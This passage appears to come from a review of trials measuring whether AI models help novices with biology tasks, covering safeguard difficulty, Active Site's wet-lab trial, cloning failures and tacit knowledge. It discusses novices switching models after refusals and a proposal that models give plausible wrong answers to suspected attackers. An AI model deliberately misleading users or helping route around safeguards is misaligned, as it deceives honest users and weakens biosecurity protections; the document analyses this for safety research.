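All participants in the model arm used models with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards", and conclude that current safety techniques hardly reduce dangerous use of models in biology. In their abstract, they restate the finding as most participants having "reported little difficulty". Scale AI went a little further in its summary, describing nearly 90% as "indicating no meaningful barriers".

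But the researchers inferred the 89.6% figure from what people did not mention. A language model labelled reflections "jailbreak difficulty" when someone described struggling with refusals or safety filters. It applied this label to 10.4% of the model arm, and the 89.6% is the remainder. The published percentages for the model arm all fit a total of 77, which is more than the 57 people in the study, so each unit may be one person's work on one benchmark. If so, eight reflections or sets of reflections mentioned difficulty and 69 did not.

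Participants' silence about refusals is weak evidence. The suggested questions for their reflections covered when they felt stuck and when a model was unhelpful or frustrating, but none was about refusals. Participants who met a refusal and quickly got an answer from another model might not have thought it worth mentioning, and those who never asked anything sensitive had no refusal to report. Another label in the same analysis, "LLM refusal", applied to 24.7% of the model arm but also to 22.1% of the internet-only arm, which had no model that could refuse. The published list of definitions does not explain this label, so the label cannot show how often participants met refusals.

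The study's platform logged nearly every message to the models, so Zhang and colleagues could have counted refusals directly, as OpenAI did for its students' conversations in 2024. They give no such figure, and they also do not say how often people changed models after a refusal. *Novice Uplift?* criticizes this second omission, since Zhang and colleagues offered several models partly because attackers might combine them.

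The blog post also argues that most of the tasks were too harmless to trigger safeguards, so the lack of difficulty was to be expected. This is largely right. A multiple-choice question about a failed experiment looks like something a student or researcher might ask, and a model that refused it would be of little use to either. An openly harmful request, by contrast, reveals a dangerous purpose or asks for help with a weapon as a whole. The study shows that safeguards rarely stopped novices from getting help with harmless-looking biology questions, but it provides little evidence of how safeguards would handle openly harmful requests.

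However, the post goes too far in treating Long-Form Virology as the only task with potential for misuse. One ABC-Bench task involves evading companies' checks on DNA orders, and the forum post on the virology test calls expert-level troubleshooting "inherently dual-use", meaning useful for good or harm. Attackers would also need answers to many ordinary-looking questions, so a safeguard that blocks only openly harmful requests could leave much of a model's usefulness to them intact.

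Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter attackers better than refusals, which are easy to recognize. *Novice Uplift?* describes this as the study's most useful finding, but the study did not compare the two approaches. The participants' overconfidence gives some reason to think that false answers would fool novices. These answers would fool honest users just as easily whenever a model misclassified a legitimate question as dangerous.

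## Active Site's laboratory trial with novices

Zhang and colleagues showed that novices with models could answer questions about laboratory work roughly as well as experts without them. Active Site tested whether novices with models could do the work. It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a stocked laboratory to attempt five tasks, and found no sign that the models helped participants complete the whole sequence. The three central tasks were finished by 5.2% of the model arm and 6.6% of the internet-only arm.

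The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the results appeared in February 2026. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, calls the trial the largest and longest in-person randomized trial on AI and biology. Luca Righetti, one of the researchers, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The Frontier Model Forum provided part of the money and had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

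### Participants and tasks

The trial accepted only people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates in their early twenties, and nearly nine in ten participants studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). On a questionnaire about earlier laboratory work, the two arms averaged 4.4 and 5.0 points out of 30. The 127 people who took a non-verbal reasoning test at the end of the trial averaged about 115, against a population average of 100. A "novice" in this trial was therefore typically an able science student who had done little laboratory work. Such students fit the "basic technical backgrounds" in Anthropic's policy more closely than Zhang and colleagues' non-STEM cohort did.

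Before random assignment, all participants took a four-hour course on language models that did not focus on any one company's product. They worked through exercises on writing prompts, having a model read images and documents, and guarding against invented facts. The examples were generic and did not come from the trial's tasks.

On average, participants attended 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions. Staff supervised safety but gave no technical guidance. Participants worked alone and had to work out which procedures, materials and equipment to use. They could read online forums but were not allowed to post questions or study at home. A beginner outside the trial could post questions and study at home, so these restrictions may have lowered success in both arms.

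The five tasks were:

- Micropipetting, a warm-up in measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately.
- Cell culture, which means keeping human cells alive and growing over several generations.
- Molecular cloning, which means joining pieces of DNA into larger constructs.
- Virus production, with a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself.
- RNA quantification, which means measuring how much of a particular genetic molecule a sample contains.

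The core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Together they represent much of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but participants did them as separate exercises with unrelated, low-risk materials. Completing all three is therefore easier than carrying out a whole project, which would also require combining the results, obtaining supplies and setting up a laboratory.

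Assessment was blind. Participants submitted samples under secret codes, and only two coordinators, who took no part in the assessment, knew which arm each person was in. Laboratory instruments measured most results, so a chatbot's writing style could hardly affect the scores.

The researchers changed some of the success criteria. After the trial ended, for example, they lowered the threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level because the supplies they had provided limited how much anyone could make. They did this before learning which participants had used models, so they could not have chosen the threshold to favour either arm.

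### Models without classifiers

Participants in the model arm could use all the frontier (most advanced) models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the start these included Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the Gemini 2.5 series, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. The researchers chose the three companies because their models did best on biology benchmarks, and they blocked all others. They added GPT-5 on 7 August, for the last 12 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, for the last five. Most of the trial therefore tested models that were available in June 2025.

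OpenAI's models produced about 42% of the text that participants received, Gemini 33% and Claude 26%, so the result is weak evidence about any one company's models.

The models ran without safety classifiers, so classifiers cannot explain the low success rate in the model arm. But Active Site does not describe its models as research-only versions, so they may still have refused some requests because of their training. In a companion study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues write more loosely that "some relevant models" had their biosecurity safeguards removed, which could suggest that the models answered everything.

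Refusals probably mattered little on these tasks, because growing cells and joining pieces of DNA are routine laboratory work. But the same models might have refused to help with a dangerous pathogen, so the trial cannot show how much trained refusals would hinder an attacker or how much a research-only model would help one.

The researchers also had to keep participants in the internet-only arm from using language models, and they seem to have largely succeeded. In an exit survey, 65 of the 69 people who answered said they had never used an AI tool during the trial, two said they had used one once, and two said they had used one occasionally. Seven people did not answer.

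### The main result

Four of the 77 people in the model arm completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 in the internet-only arm. The risk ratio is

(4 / 77) / (5 / 76) = 0.79

with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the models had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time (p = 0.76 in a one-sided test). This is a null result, and a very imprecise one because so few people succeeded. With just two more successes, the model arm would have been ahead, at 7.8%.

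Active Site explains that a participant had to pass every core task, so one or two lucky people could swing the result. The successes were also concentrated among fewer people than chance would suggest. In the model arm, 12 people succeeded at molecular cloning and 14 at virus production. If the two outcomes were independent, about two people would have succeeded at both (77 × 12/77 × 14/77 ≈ 2.2), but at least four did. In the internet-only arm, the same calculation gives 1.7 people, but at least five succeeded at both. Some participants were evidently much more able or persistent than others, and the main result depends heavily on which arm those few people happened to be in.

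### Individual tasks and intermediate steps

The model arm had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

| Task | Model arm | Internet-only arm | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
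| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Cell culture came closest to a statistically significant difference, with a p-value of 0.059 in a one-sided test. The difference was larger among the 64 people in each arm who attended at least 35 sessions or finished all five tasks early: 79.7% succeeded at cell culture in the model arm and 62.5% in the internet-only arm (p = 0.025). This is the trial's best evidence that the models helped, but people who stay to the end may differ from those who leave, and access to a model could affect who stays, so random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. The researchers also didn't correct for testing several tasks, arguing that each task reflects a separate skill. That is reasonable, but the result would not be significant under a Bonferroni correction for five tasks,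 which would lower the threshold to 0.01.

The models also seem to have saved time. Half of the model arm had succeeded at cell culture by about day 31, and half of the internet-only arm by about day 45. Participants who succeeded needed a median of three attempts with models and four without. Saving time matters more under the trial's eight-week limit than it would for someone with no deadline, who could make another attempt.

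The clearest gain was, surprisingly, in cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners because it relies on tacit knowledge. Yet more than half of the internet-only arm succeeded at it without a teacher or a model. More than four in five participants in each arm failed at molecular cloning, which involves more planning on a computer.

Comparisons of single tasks are also complicated because participants chose how to divide their time, had to grow cells successfully before attempting virus production, and could not start RNA quantification until session 23. Someone who finished cell culture early had more time for everything else, so the model arm's higher success rate in virus production may reflect good advice about producing viruses or just an earlier start.

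#### Planned and later analyses

The researchers registered the trial before participants began and registered a detailed analysis plan during it, before they knew which arm each participant was in.

| Analysis | When chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Planned, main outcome | 5.2% against 6.6% |
| Success on individual tasks | Planned, secondary | No significant difference |
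| Participants who met the attendance rule | Planned, supporting | Significant gain in cell culture only |
| Time to success | Planned, exploratory | Faster in micropipetting and cell culture |
| All tasks pooled | Later | Risk ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Furthest step reached | Not among the planned outcomes | 81% to 96% probability of a benefit, depending on the task |

The pooled estimate comes from a Bayesian model, which combines the data with starting assumptions to give a probability for each possible size of effect. The researchers assumed that the AI models' effects on the five tasks were related but not identical, so the results for each task influenced the estimates for the others. They also accounted for differences in skill between participants. Their best estimate is that AI models raised the chance of success on a typical task by about 42%. The range of 0.74 to 2.62 extends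 from a reduction of about a quarter to a chance of success more than two and a half times as high.

This estimate is compatible with the main result. It is more precise because it uses results from all the tasks, including those of the many people who passed one or two, while the main outcome only separates nine people from the other 144. However, it describes a person's chances on one task, not on a sequence of them.

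The researchers divided four tasks into steps, from starting the task through choosing materials to the final result, and recorded how far each participant got. On all four tasks, people with models were more likely to get further. Active Site reports that the model arm was ahead on 16 of the 17 steps, all except the last step of molecular cloning.

The result of 16 out of 17 is less conclusive than it seems because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three, and the same people attempted several tasks, so a few able participants could put their arm ahead on many steps. The Bayesian model of progress avoids part of this problem by counting each person once per task. Its probabilities of 81% to 96% indicate that some benefit is likely, but they don't show that it is large. Getting further is useful to someone who can keep trying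 after eight weeks, but an incomplete procedure produces nothing by itself.

### What forecasters had expected

While the trial was running, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its main result. Parry and colleagues report that the group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Internet-only arm | Model arm |
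|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The trial's designers had been more optimistic than the median forecaster. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, based on pilot simulations.

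The 12% forecast for the internet-only arm could have been right, because by the usual formula five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The forecast for the model arm was clearly too high, because four successes among 77 are compatible with a rate of at most about 13%. The typical forecaster's main error was therefore to expect far too much from adding a model.

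The virologists instead greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed even without a model, perhaps because the work had become routine for them. They expected models to raise the success rate from 30% to 40%, a proportionally smaller increase than the doubling the superforecasters expected. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups are uncertain.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered a second survey, knowing the trial's result. The result changed their view of the danger only a little. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. They also expected slow progress. Their median forecast for the success rate in the model arm was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026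 and 11% if someone repeated it in 2030.

However, the forecasters did treat such trials as relevant to the risk. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7%. Writing for METR, Righetti points out that experts had disagreed widely about how well novices would do without a model, and that the trial provided a baseline for judging later results.

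### Evidence on skill with models

Models that outscored experts on benchmarks gave novices far less help than expected, possibly because the novices did not use them well. Use was very uneven according to the records. Over eight weeks, the amount of model text per person ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly a million English words.

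About 40% of participants in the model arm never uploaded an image, although the course had covered image tools and a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. Righetti gives this as an example of how participants may be slow to learn what a model can do. The figure may be somewhat too high, because Claude's records did not include files and the researchers could count uploads only to OpenAI's and Google's models. Anyone who sent photographs only to Claude would count as never having uploaded one.

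The researchers checked whether experience, reasoning ability or heavier use of the models predicted success at cell culture. Each figure below is for an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary) in a characteristic. The middle column gives the odds ratio for success, and the last column the factor by which the models' effect on the odds changes. A value of 1 means no difference.

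| Characteristic | Success at cell culture | Effect of having models |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier biology experience | 1.02 (0.72 to 1.43) | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) |
| Earlier experience with language models | 1.05 (0.75 to 1.48) | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) |
| Non-verbal reasoning | 1.91 (1.24 to 2.94) | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) |
| Tokens used (model arm only) | 1.39 (0.71 to 2.73) | |
| Images uploaded (model arm only) | 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52) | |

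Only non-verbal reasoning clearly predicted success, and participants who scored one standard deviation higher on it had almost twice the odds of succeeding. They did better in both arms, so there is no sign that good reasoners gained more from the models. Neither biology experience nor experience with language models measurably changed the outcome or the models' effect. People who used the models more did not do measurably better.

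The researchers take the usage figures as evidence against a simple relationship in which more use brings more success. That conclusion is weak because nobody randomly assigned participants to use the models more or less. Participants whose cells kept dying may have asked far more questions than those whose cells thrived, so heavy use could accompany failure even if every answer helped. The interval for tokens is also wide enough to include almost a tripling of the odds of success.

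Token counts are a poor measure of skill, because one well-chosen question with a photograph may be more useful than many vague ones, and some models write more than others.

The figures for earlier experience avoid part of this problem because participants reported their experience before they started. If experience with language models had greatly increased uplift, the ratio in the last column should be well above 1, but it is 0.57 and the interval ends at 1.16. This is some evidence against a large benefit from ordinary familiarity with chatbots. It is much weaker evidence about actual prompting skill, since participants rated their own experience and the course may have narrowed the differences between them. The trial also cannot show what a trained biologist would have gained, because the eligibility rule excluded anyone with much biology experience.

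All of these checks also cover only cell culture, which had enough successes and failures to analyse but depends heavily on manual work. Prompting skill might matter more in molecular cloning, where participants had to plan their constructs on a computer before starting lab work. But only 12 people in the model arm succeeded at that task, too few for a useful comparison.

A trial could test prompting skill directly by giving everyone in the model arm the same models and randomly assigning some of them to much longer training. The researchers recommend stronger and more frequent training in future studies, but if everyone received it, any increase in uplift since 2025 could be due to either the training or better models.

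### Benchmarks or users

The researchers offer two explanations for the gap between the models' benchmark scores and the trial's result. The first is that benchmarks overstate how much models help novices, because experts write the questions, while novices may not know what to ask or whether an answer is wrong. The second is that some of the work may be easier to learn by watching someone do it than by reading text.

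The other explanation is that the trial understates what more proficient users could achieve. Participants had only a four-hour course, and many left useful features unused. Righetti adds that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

These explanations imply different risks. If novices know too little biology to judge a model's answers, a would-be attacker with the same background will struggle too, at least until models make fewer mistakes or guide beginners better. If the trial's participants mainly lacked practice with the models, a motivated person could get enough practice with the same models in a few months.

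In exit surveys, both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual model. The researchers take this as a sign that beginners need demonstrations, but the internet-only arm had no models to rate, and the model arm's votes were split among several. The model arm also became less confident between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helpful. This may be because the models gave bad advice or because participants never learned to get good advice from them, and the surveys do not settle which.

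The researchers acknowledge that both explanations may be true, since a novice's vague question may lead a model to give a wrong answer that the novice cannot recognise as wrong. The participants' conversations with the models are better evidence than usage totals. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded from the conversations that both wrong advice and a lack of hands-on skill contributed to the low success rate.

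## How novices used the models in the laboratory

A novice who fails a laboratory task with access to a chatbot may have asked it poor questions, received wrong answers, or carried out good instructions badly. Success rates alone don't show which of these happened, so two groups of researchers studied what participants did. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, published a pilot in December 2025 in which observers watched novices work. In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND published their analysis of the conversations and notebooks from Active Site's trial.

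### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes ten Los Alamos employees with no wet-lab experience. The researchers randomly assigned five to use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, and the other five to use only the internet. Over about three days, each person tried to put a supplied piece of DNA into common laboratory bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein. Anyone who failed could try once more.

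| Outcome | Internet only (5 people) | ChatGPT and internet (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Tests confirmed the protein | 2 | 3 |

The ChatGPT group's apparent advantage in the first row could be due to chance. If ChatGPT had no effect, at least three of the four early finishers would still be in its group about 26% of the time. Five of the six people who failed on their first attempt did so on the second day, when they had to grow a culture to the right stage before going on.

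Experts also helped participants who got stuck, for example by working with them on another prompt without telling them the next step. The pilot therefore provides little evidence of how novices would prompt a model unaided. The researchers acknowledge that the help may also have raised the internet-only results. They concluded that the task was too easy to measure uplift well, since most people could finish it without AI.

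The study's observations of volunteers are more useful than its scores. While developing the study, the researchers gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, expecting beginners to prefer this to text, but volunteers found it distracting. It interrupted them with questions, some disliked its voice, and it was hard to point the camera at the work. It also repeatedly told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 seemed to solve that problem, but its answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed volunteers down.

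*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, argues that a confident error of this kind can waste hours and tempt a beginner to improvise unsafely. A novice cannot easily tell whether the advice is wrong or they are looking at the wrong machine. The mistake has little to do with biology, and a written test would probably miss it because the grader has no machine to check the answer against.

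The Los Alamos researchers suggest that models could refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment. Refusing might slow an untrained attacker, but it would also hinder students with the same question, many of whom could find a video instead.

### Where the cloning task went wrong

People in the model arm of Active Site's trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, according to Hong and colleagues. The models gave them usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for molecular cloning. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than those with only the internet, but the two arms requested the right materials at similar rates.

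A missing red button is easy to notice, but someone who has chosen the wrong piece of DNA may not find out until the experiment fails, and even then may blame their own technique.

Rodriguez and colleagues followed the model arm's 77 participants through the cloning task. Before the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a collection of 17 and decide how to join them, which they could do entirely on a computer. The analysts expected models to be good at this if participants supplied enough context.

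Sixty people requested materials, and the trial originally coded 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But many had asked for several fragments, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues went through the laboratory notebooks and recoded each person by the fragments they used in their last attempt.

| What happened to the 77 participants | Original coding | After recoding |
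|---|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 | 17 |
| Chose the wrong fragments | 4 | 27 |
| Chose the right fragments but the wrong method | not separated | 4 |
| Had a possible route to success but failed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

The recoding reduced the number of participants who could have succeeded in the laboratory from 56 to 29. Twelve succeeded under either coding, so the success rate at the hands-on step rose from 21% to 41%. The recoding also changed the apparent reason for most failures. In the original coding, 44 of the 65 people who failed had requested the right materials, which suggested that they lacked laboratory skill. After recoding, 17 had a workable plan and still failed, while 31 used a plan that could not have worked.

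Even those 17 may not all have lacked manual skill. Some may have run out of time or followed bad advice about the laboratory work. The other 17, who never requested materials, are even harder to classify. Some had probably stopped attending, since 13 people in the model arm missed the trial's attendance target.

#### What 12 out of 29 means

Rodriguez and colleagues say that the hands-on success rate "could be as high as 41%". This caution is necessary because the 29 people with a workable plan were not a random sample of novices. They had already solved a difficult problem on the computer, so they may have been more careful, more persistent or better at following instructions than the others, and these qualities also help in a laboratory.

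If the 31 people with unworkable plans had been given the right fragments and method, and had then succeeded half as often as the 29, about six more people would have succeeded, for a total of about 18 out of 60, or roughly 31%. The sample is also small, so even for people just like the 29, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 26% to 59%.

Coding people by their last attempt can also obscure why they failed. Someone might have started with the right fragments, failed because of poor technique, blamed the fragments and switched to the wrong ones. The recoding would count that person as having planned badly, although the first failure was in the laboratory. It would also count someone who found the right fragments only in the final week as having planned well, although that person had little time to practise using them.

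The Los Alamos researchers recommend dividing a task into independent segments, so that a participant who fails one can still attempt the next. This would avoid much of the problem. In a cloning trial, researchers could give everyone a correct plan after the planning stage. They could then measure the success rate at the hands-on step across all participants, and the difference between the arms would show whether a model helps with that step.

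#### Wrong advice or poor questions

A wrong fragment in a notebook could be the model's mistake or the participant's. The model may have had all the information it needed and still given a wrong answer. The participant may have asked which fragments to use without showing the model their sequences, or may have ignored good advice. Models often gave incorrect advice in the conversations, and Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the low uplift may be partly due to the models' mistakes rather than "an irreducible hands-on skill barrier".

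Their recount is strong evidence that many participants failed before hands-on skill could matter, but weaker evidence about uplift, which depends on how the internet-only arm performed. Fourteen of the 76 people in that arm succeeded at cloning, so at least 14 worked out a viable plan without a model. Bad advice can explain why the models gave their users no advantage, but it would have put those users at a disadvantage only if they would have chosen better on their own.

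Because of these errors, trusting models more may not always help novices. In Active Site's cloning task, someone who accepted every answer would often have gone into the laboratory with the wrong DNA. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, suggested that participants in their computer-based study relied on models too little.

The errors may also explain why participants with models lost confidence in them during the trial, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Participants in both arms reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the model arm's disappointment to the models rather than to the difficulty of the work.

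### Newer models and poor prompts

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared models from mid-2025 with models from 2026 on the choice of fragments and method. The older models made several serious mistakes that the newer ones did not, and they performed much worse with low-quality prompts.

Novices cannot use much of a model's ability if it gives the right answer only when the user supplies the right files and asks a precise question. They would get more from a newer model that can interpret a vague question or request the missing information, without having learned anything. Users may therefore need less prompting skill as models improve.

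In the invented example of dilution near the start of this report, only 40% of participants used the model properly, and the measured gain was 0.4 × 0.7 × 30 = 8.4 points. If a new model were no better for skilled users but twice as many people could use it properly, the gain would be

0.8 × 0.7 × 30 = 16.8 points

Measured uplift would double even though the model's best answers had not improved. A benchmark made up only of clear, complete questions would not show the change.

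Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials with better models could find more uplift. The prediction is reasonable, but giving a new model the questions from an old trial cannot confirm it, because the participants wrote each message in response to the previous answer. Given different answers, they would have asked different questions and perhaps made new mistakes. A correct answer also does not help a participant who does not believe it or who has already requested other materials.

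Participants would also still have to do the laboratory work. Suppose a 2026 model had given a workable plan to all 60 people who requested materials. If they had all succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the model arm, or 32%, would have completed the cloning task. If those who originally had unworkable plans had succeeded only half as often as the rest, the figure would be 24%. In the internet-only arm, 18% completed the task. Under these assumptions, better advice on this step could have produced a gain of about 6 to 14 percentage points over the internet-only arm, and cloning was only one of the three core tasks.

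Choosing fragments is also the kind of problem models should improve at fastest, because all the necessary information can be put into text. Progress there does not guarantee similar progress in, for example, recognising from a poor photograph why a culture is dying. But a test of one step leaves out some ways a better model could help. For instance, participants with a workable plan in the second week instead of the sixth would have had a month longer to practise.

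### How much protection inexperience gives

After Active Site's trial, some people argued that the result confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge, while others thought that the models had not been good enough. The recount of the cloning task supports the second view, at least for that task. But even if a model always gave correct advice, we still wouldn't know how quickly a beginner could learn to follow it.

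Jia and colleagues argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They rank these skills by how long a beginner needs to acquire them:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
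| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but claim that the simplest route to causing harm requires only the basic skills, which are common and well documented. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. Many procedures also tolerate a fair number of mistakes.

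The number of graduates shows that people can learn these skills, but students have teachers who correct them, and the figures don't count people who tried alone and gave up. The two laboratory trials are better evidence. At Los Alamos, seven of ten beginners finished a three-day procedure within two attempts, though with supplied materials and experts nearby. In Active Site's trial, where nobody gave technical help, 95 of 153 novices learned within eight weeks to keep human cells alive over several generations. Both results support the claim that beginners can learn basic techniques in weeks.

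*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article from Georgetown University, argues, by contrast, that assessments of the threat from AI give too much weight to knowledge that people can write down and too little to tacit knowledge, the difficulty of combining the stages of a weapons project, and the need for a lasting organisation of people and equipment. It argues that governments should concentrate on making it harder to acquire expertise and to combine the stages, rather than turning first to regulating new technology.

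Active Site's main result also fits this argument, since only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, even though the trial did not require them to combine the results. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which techniques an attacker needs and how hard they are to combine, and less about how long each one takes to learn. Neither laboratory trial tested how hard the techniques are to combine. It is difficult to settle in public which techniques an attacker needs, because a detailed argument that some route is easy would have to describe the route.

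In Active Site's trial, the clearest gain was in cell culture, which is largely manual, while the models often failed at planning the cloning. The trials therefore count against a simple version of the tacit-knowledge argument, in which models help with planning but are useless for bench work. Written advice cannot replace practice, but it may help a beginner acquire manual skill by explaining what to practise and what a healthy result looks like.

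Automation could make some of that practice unnecessary. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn ordinary-language requests into experiments and operate the instruments. Users need much less hands-on skill. But people built the laboratory, prepared its materials and dealt with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells. Turner points out that the system still depends on human expertise, though not necessarily the user's, and that the experiments do not show that a novice could use such a laboratory for dangerous work.

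## What the trials together show about skill and access

Anthropic's 2025 trial and the Scale AI and SecureBio study found large gains from models. RAND, OpenAI, Los Alamos and Active Site found small gains or none. The table lists one trial from each group of researchers, with OpenAI's two cohorts on separate rows.

| Trial | Participants | Training in model use | Time per person | Models | Access | Task | Result with and without models |
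|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 36 researchers in 12 teams | Two-page guide | Up to 80 hours | Summer 2023 | Safeguarded | Attack plan | 0.22 points lower on a 9-point scale |
| OpenAI, experts | 50 biologists with PhDs | Short course | Up to 5 hours | GPT-4, 2023 | Research-only | Written answers | 0.88 points higher out of 10 |
| OpenAI, students | 50 people with some university biology | Short course | Up to 5 hours | GPT-4, 2023 | Safeguarded | Written answers | 0.25 points higher out of 10 |
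| Los Alamos | 10 employees with no wet-lab experience | Help with prompts during the trial | About 3 days | o1, 2024 | ChatGPT | Wet lab | 4 of 5 finished, against 3 of 5 |
| Anthropic | Novices in groups of 8 to 10 | None | Up to 2 days | Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Research-only | Acquisition plan | 63% against 25% |
| Scale AI and SecureBio | 57 novices | None described | Up to 13 hours per task | Mid-2025 | Safeguarded | Written and coding tasks | About 17% against 5% |
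| Active Site | 153 novices | Four-hour course | 39 four-hour sessions | Mid-2025 | Classifier-off | Wet lab | 5.2% against 6.6% |

No two rows with different results differ in only one other column. Even OpenAI's two cohorts, which did the same tasks in the same study, differ in both expertise and access. Statistical adjustment can't separate the causes either. A regression with a constant and one coefficient for each of the six characteristics has seven unknowns, so it would normally fit seven results perfectly, whatever they were. The results are also in different units.

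### Which differences fit the results

Model access alone does not explain why some trials found large gains and others found small ones. Research-only models raised scores by less than a point for OpenAI's experts and by 38 percentage points for Anthropic's novices. Safeguarded models produced no measurable gain for RAND's teams but more than tripled accuracy in the Scale AI and SecureBio study. Inexperience doesn't explain the difference either, since novices took part both in the trials with the largest gains and in Active Site's trial, which did not find a large gain.

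OpenAI and Active Site gave their participants a course in using models and found little uplift, while the two trials that found large gains apparently offered no course. This is presumably because the trials with courses used either an old model or a wet lab, not because the courses made the models less useful.

Model generation and task together do fit the results. Both large gains came from 2025 models on desk work. Models from 2023 added little even to desk work, and those from 2025 did little to help people complete a long laboratory sequence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* similarly distinguishes uplift in knowledge from "real uplift risk", which concerns what an unskilled person can do in an actual laboratory. This is the simplest explanation of the table, but with so few results, it is easy to find some pair of characteristics that fits them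 after seeing them.

Some pairs of trials support it a little further. The standard GPT-4 that OpenAI used dates from June 2023, so it is from the same generation as RAND's models. OpenAI's experts had doctorates in biology, took a short course and used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse requests, but they still gained less than a point. Removing refusals from a 2023 model was evidently not enough to produce a large effect on those tasks.

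The Scale AI and SecureBio study and Active Site's trial used many of the same models. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, Zhang and colleagues kept the safeguards on and describe no training, choices that should have reduced uplift if they had any effect. In Active Site's trial, Hong and colleagues turned the classifiers off and gave everyone a course. Yet Zhang and colleagues found a much larger gain, so differences in access and training probably do not explain the gap between the results. The most likely reason is that the tasks differed, though Active Site's participants also had far more time, which may have let people without models catch up.

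Anthropic and RAND each asked participants for plans, but their trials differed in both model generation and access, so comparing them cannot show how much either difference mattered.

### Comparisons inside the trials

A comparison within one trial at least holds the model generation and the task fixed. Four such comparisons bear on skill or access.

RAND's crimson and black cells had no internet-only counterparts, so their scores measure how well three particular teams planned, not how much a model helped them. The difference in gains between OpenAI's two cohorts reflects the combined effect of more expertise, fewer refusals and less everyday experience with chatbots.

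Active Site ran subgroup checks to test whether people with more experience gained more from models in cell culture. The trial randomized access to models but not experience, so even a clear result would have shown who gains more, but not that experience was the reason. Hong and colleagues report that one standard deviation more earlier experience with language models went with 1.35 times the odds of success in the internet-only arm and 0.78 times the odds in the model arm, and both intervals include 1. Chance is the most likely explanation, since it is hard to see why familiarity with chatbots would help only the people who had no chatbot.

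The Scale AI and SecureBio study compared novices using models with the models alone, which shows how much of a model's test performance was missing from its users' answers. The comparison did not vary the users' skill, so it cannot show whether training would have recovered any of the loss.

Records of how people used the models don't fill these gaps, because participants chose their own methods. Mouton and colleagues distinguish "centaur" users, who divide the work between themselves and the model, from "cyborg" users, who involve the model throughout. Some RAND teams tried the cyborg approach, but most went back to the centaur approach. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, participants used the Deep Research tool on only 37.5% of the tasks for which they had models. Either pattern could reflect poor prompting skill or a sensible judgement about when the model was worth using.

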